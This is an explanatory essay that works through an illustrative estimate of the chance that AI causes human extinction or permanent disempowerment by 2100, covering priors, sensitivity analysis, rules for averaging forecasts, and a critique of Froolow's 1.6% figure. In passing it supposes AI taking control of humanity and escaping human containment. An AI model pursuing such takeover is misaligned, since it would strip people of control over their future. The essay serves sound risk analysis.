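The question is whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Every input below is illustrative. Some are published figures, but using them here is a judgement, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Extinction by 2100

The analyst starts with the comparison cases. Freitas-Groff's average probabilities of extinction, once superhuman AI exists, range from 0.03% to 4%, and the analyst carries both ends of that range through the calculation as priors. She adds no separate allowance for having picked the wrong comparison cases, because using two very different priors already accounts for that possibility.

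She then adjusts the prior for physical limits. She assumes that half of the prior risk comes from a direct attack on humanity and half from AI that takes control first and causes extinction later. If the arguments about physical limits are sound, they remove 90% of the first half. They don't affect the second half, but she thinks late arrival and slow growth in robots and computing power would push 10% of it past 2100. The remaining share of the risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. She might have cut the risk of direct attack further if Freitas-Groff's classes had not included asteroids and pandemics, which already reflect how hard it is to kill scattered survivors.

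She gives these arguments a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are wrong, she has only the comparison cases, so the risk goes back to the full prior. The share of the prior that remains is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

She uses a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for current evidence, because the incidents of 2026 were alarming but developers responded to some of them. Evidence of fast progress affects only the last input, the chance that superhuman AI arrives before 2100. She sets that at 80%, the figure the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave for AGI.

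| Step | Illustrative input | Low prior | High prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison cases | 0.03% or 4% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Physical and engineering limits | Remove half of the risk | 0.015% | 2% |
| Argument error | 20% chance that the limits fail | 0.018% | 2.4% |
| Current evidence | Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 0.027% | 3.6% |
| Arrival by 2100 | 80% | 0.022% | 2.8% |

Her estimate ranges from about 0.02% to 3%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and the median AI specialist gave 3%, so her range is not unusual. Extending the frequency curve in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* to extinction gives 0.015% to 1.5% over 74 years, depending on how steeply the curve falls. This overlaps her range but doesn't confirm it, because AI caused none of the disasters the curve is based on.

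### Which input moves the answer most

A prior of 1% gives an estimate of 0.72%. She tests the inputs by changing one at a time from this baseline.

| Input | Illustrative range | Estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.03% to 4% | 0.022% to 2.8% | 130 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 to 5 | 0.24% to 2.3% | 10 |
| Risk removed by the limits, if sound | 90% to none | 0.34% to 1.2% | 3.6 |
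| Chance of arrival by 2100 | 50% to 95% | 0.45% to 0.85% | 1.9 |
| Chance that the limits fail | 5% to 50% | 0.63% to 0.90% | 1.4 |

Her estimate depends far more on the prior than on anything else. A good reason to think that AI does or doesn't resemble a new species could change the estimate a hundredfold, while another year of work on nuclear winter would barely change it.

The ranking depends on the ranges she tried, so she should choose ranges that she thinks are about equally likely to contain the right value. If she tests too narrow a range for one input and too wide a range for another, she will overstate the importance of the second relative to the first.

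Changing one input at a time can also hide how they interact. The chance that the limits fail comes last in the table only because the limits remove just half the risk. If they removed 99.9% of it, raising the chance of failure from 5% to 50% would make the estimate almost ten times as high.

Her range of 0.02% to 3% comes from varying only the prior, so it is not a confidence interval. The estimate runs from about 0.001% with all five inputs at their lowest values to 16% with all five at their highest. All five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but a general tendency to optimism or pessimism could skew several of them the same way.

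### The same steps for disempowerment

Permanent loss of human control needs a different prior. Freitas-Groff's mean estimate is that AGI will control about 16% to 26% of the resources that humans have now. This is an expected share, not the probability of disempowerment. An expected share of 26% could mean a 26% chance that AI takes everything, or a certainty that AI will hold about a quarter, which might leave people in charge. The chance that AI takes everything can't be higher than the expected share, so 26% is a ceiling. She uses 2% and 20% as illustrative priors.

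The limits on killing people no longer apply, because a takeover can leave everyone alive. She still assumes that delays push 10% of the risk past 2100, with a 20% chance that this argument is wrong, so 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 of the risk remains. With the same likelihood ratio and chance of arrival, the result is 2.2% to 20%.

The allowance for error in the argument from physical limits also matters much less here, because it can only restore probability that the argument removed. Doubling the chance that the argument is wrong, from 20% to 40%, would raise the extinction estimate by about a sixth but the disempowerment estimate by only about a fiftieth. The disempowerment estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the prior and the evidence about how AI systems behave.

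### Combining conflicting estimates

Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at 0.03% and another at 4%. There are three common ways to average them.

| Rule | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by two | 2.0% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the probabilities and take the square root | 0.346% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Do the same with the odds, then convert back to a probability | 0.352% |

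The plain geometric mean is ruled out because it can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The same two people put the chance of avoiding extinction at 99.97% and 96%, and the geometric mean of those is 97.96%. Adding the 0.35% for extinction gives only 98.3%. With the other two rules, the total is always 100%.

The choice between those two depends on why the estimates differ. If they follow from rival assumptions, one of which must be right, the arithmetic mean is correct. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be with a careful courier, who loses 1% of parcels, or a careless one, who loses 49%. The chance of losing it is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and a company that insured parcels on that basis would charge too little to cover its losses. If one assumption is more likely than the other, it gets more weight, as in the formula for argument error.

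The geometric mean of odds is better suited to pooling the considered judgements of people who each know something different. Suppose one person says 10% and a well-informed colleague says 0.1%. If the colleague learns more and drops to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

This rule also has some practical support. On 847 Metaculus questions with known answers, it had an average Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Both scores were calculated with more weight on recent forecasts. Without that weighting, they were 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting improved the scores about twice as much as the choice of averaging rule did. Few questions with known answers involve probabilities near 0.03%, where the choice of rule makes the most difference.

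*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean even for combining experts' estimates. In its example, someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and can't tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is simply right and the other wrong, 5.5% is the better answer, for the same reason as with the couriers. The case for the arithmetic mean is weaker if each expert has evidence that the other lacks.

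The low and high results represent rival views of what AI resembles, so the analyst should combine them with an arithmetic mean. The mean is 1.4% with equal weights and 0.3% with nine-tenths of the weight on the low view.

Freitas-Groff got 0.03% and 4% by averaging the same reference classes in different ways, which complicates this estimate. Someone who thinks one of the classes is right, but doesn't know which, should take the arithmetic average of the classes' probabilities, which leads towards the higher figure. A more careful estimate would give each class its own weight.

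### Froolow's 1.6%

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, shows how much an estimate can depend on the averaging rule. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its priorities substantially.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them about six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's premises, by which an out-of-control AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. All the answers assumed that somebody had built AGI. Multiplying the six average answers gave 18.7%.

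He then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. The products tend to be small because one low answer makes the whole product low, and no answer can exceed 100% to offset it. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10%, and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%.

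The method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord asked why we see no aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would have 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, yet there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so the average is a poor guide to whether other civilisations exist. But Froolow was averaging probabilities of catastrophe rather than numbers of civilisations. If a coin toss decides between a 1% risk and a 33% risk, the chance of catastrophe is the average, 17%.

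A critic made this point in the discussion of the essay and argued that the right figure for betting was 9.65%, the arithmetic mean of the same simulations. Froolow replied that he wasn't sure any principle favoured one mean over the other, and that his main point was about the spread of the results. But his results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability, because the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of his simulations, and those alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points.

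The spread can matter a lot when deciding what to do. If a house has a 10% chance of burning down each year, the owner should buy good insurance. If the risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, she should first find out who it was. Similarly, Froolow wants more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low, particularly whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

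However, the spread of opinions doesn't show how likely each possible world is. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on luck. Another might answer 50% because he thinks AI will prove either easy or almost impossible to control, and he doesn't know which. Research could tell us which outcome to expect only if he is right, but the survey records the same answer for both. Froolow's conclusion that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore doesn't follow from his data.

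The critic's 9.65% is the right average of the simulations, but the simulations mix answers from different people, which treats someone's pessimism about one step as unrelated to their pessimism about the next. Suppose one person answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers together gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer mixes their answers at random, the average product is 2.6%. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%.

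| Question about the 42 respondents | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What did they say, on average, when asked directly for the overall risk? | 23.2% |
| What do their own six answers imply, on average? | 17.3% |
| What is the average if answers to different steps are unrelated? | 9.65% |
| What is the geometric mean of odds of the mixed-up forecasts? | 1.6% |

The 23.2% is itself a geometric mean of odds, and it pools the respondents' overall judgements, which this method suits best. So even someone who prefers the method has little reason to report 1.6% as the community's view. All four figures come from the opinions of 42 volunteers, who may have been more worried about AI than most people.

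### Checking someone else's estimate

Five mistakes are common enough to look for in any published estimate.

- The outcome changes along the way. Write down the outcome and deadline at each step and see whether they stay the same. An author who argues for a loss of control and then concludes that everyone will die has skipped a step. In the worked example, using the high figure for disempowerment as if it were for extinction would make the answer seven times as high.
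- The author chose the reference class for its answer. Ask which other classes they considered, and repeat the calculation with the one that suits their conclusion least. If the conclusion survives only with their favourite class, they need to defend that class before anything else.
- A best guess is really an upper bound. Look for words such as "at most" and for figures that come from a record with no disasters. For the 81 harmless inventions, the upper bound was 3.6%, while a best estimate could be as low as 0.11%. Lower bounds cause trouble too. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complains that when writers argue only for the lowest figure they need, readers remember that figure and never learn the writers' actual estimates.
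- The author rules out one route and treats the whole risk as gone. Subtract only what that route contributed. If the analyst in the worked example found that a direct attack could never succeed, provided her arguments about limits were sound, her high estimate would fall from 2.8% to 2.7%. Most of the risk that remained came from AI taking control first.
- The same evidence appears twice. List the evidence behind each input and look for repeats. If the analyst counted the 2026 incidents once from company reports and again from news coverage of those reports, her high estimate would be 4.2% instead of 2.8%. Averaging her result with the forecasts of people who had reacted to the same incidents could repeat the mistake less visibly.
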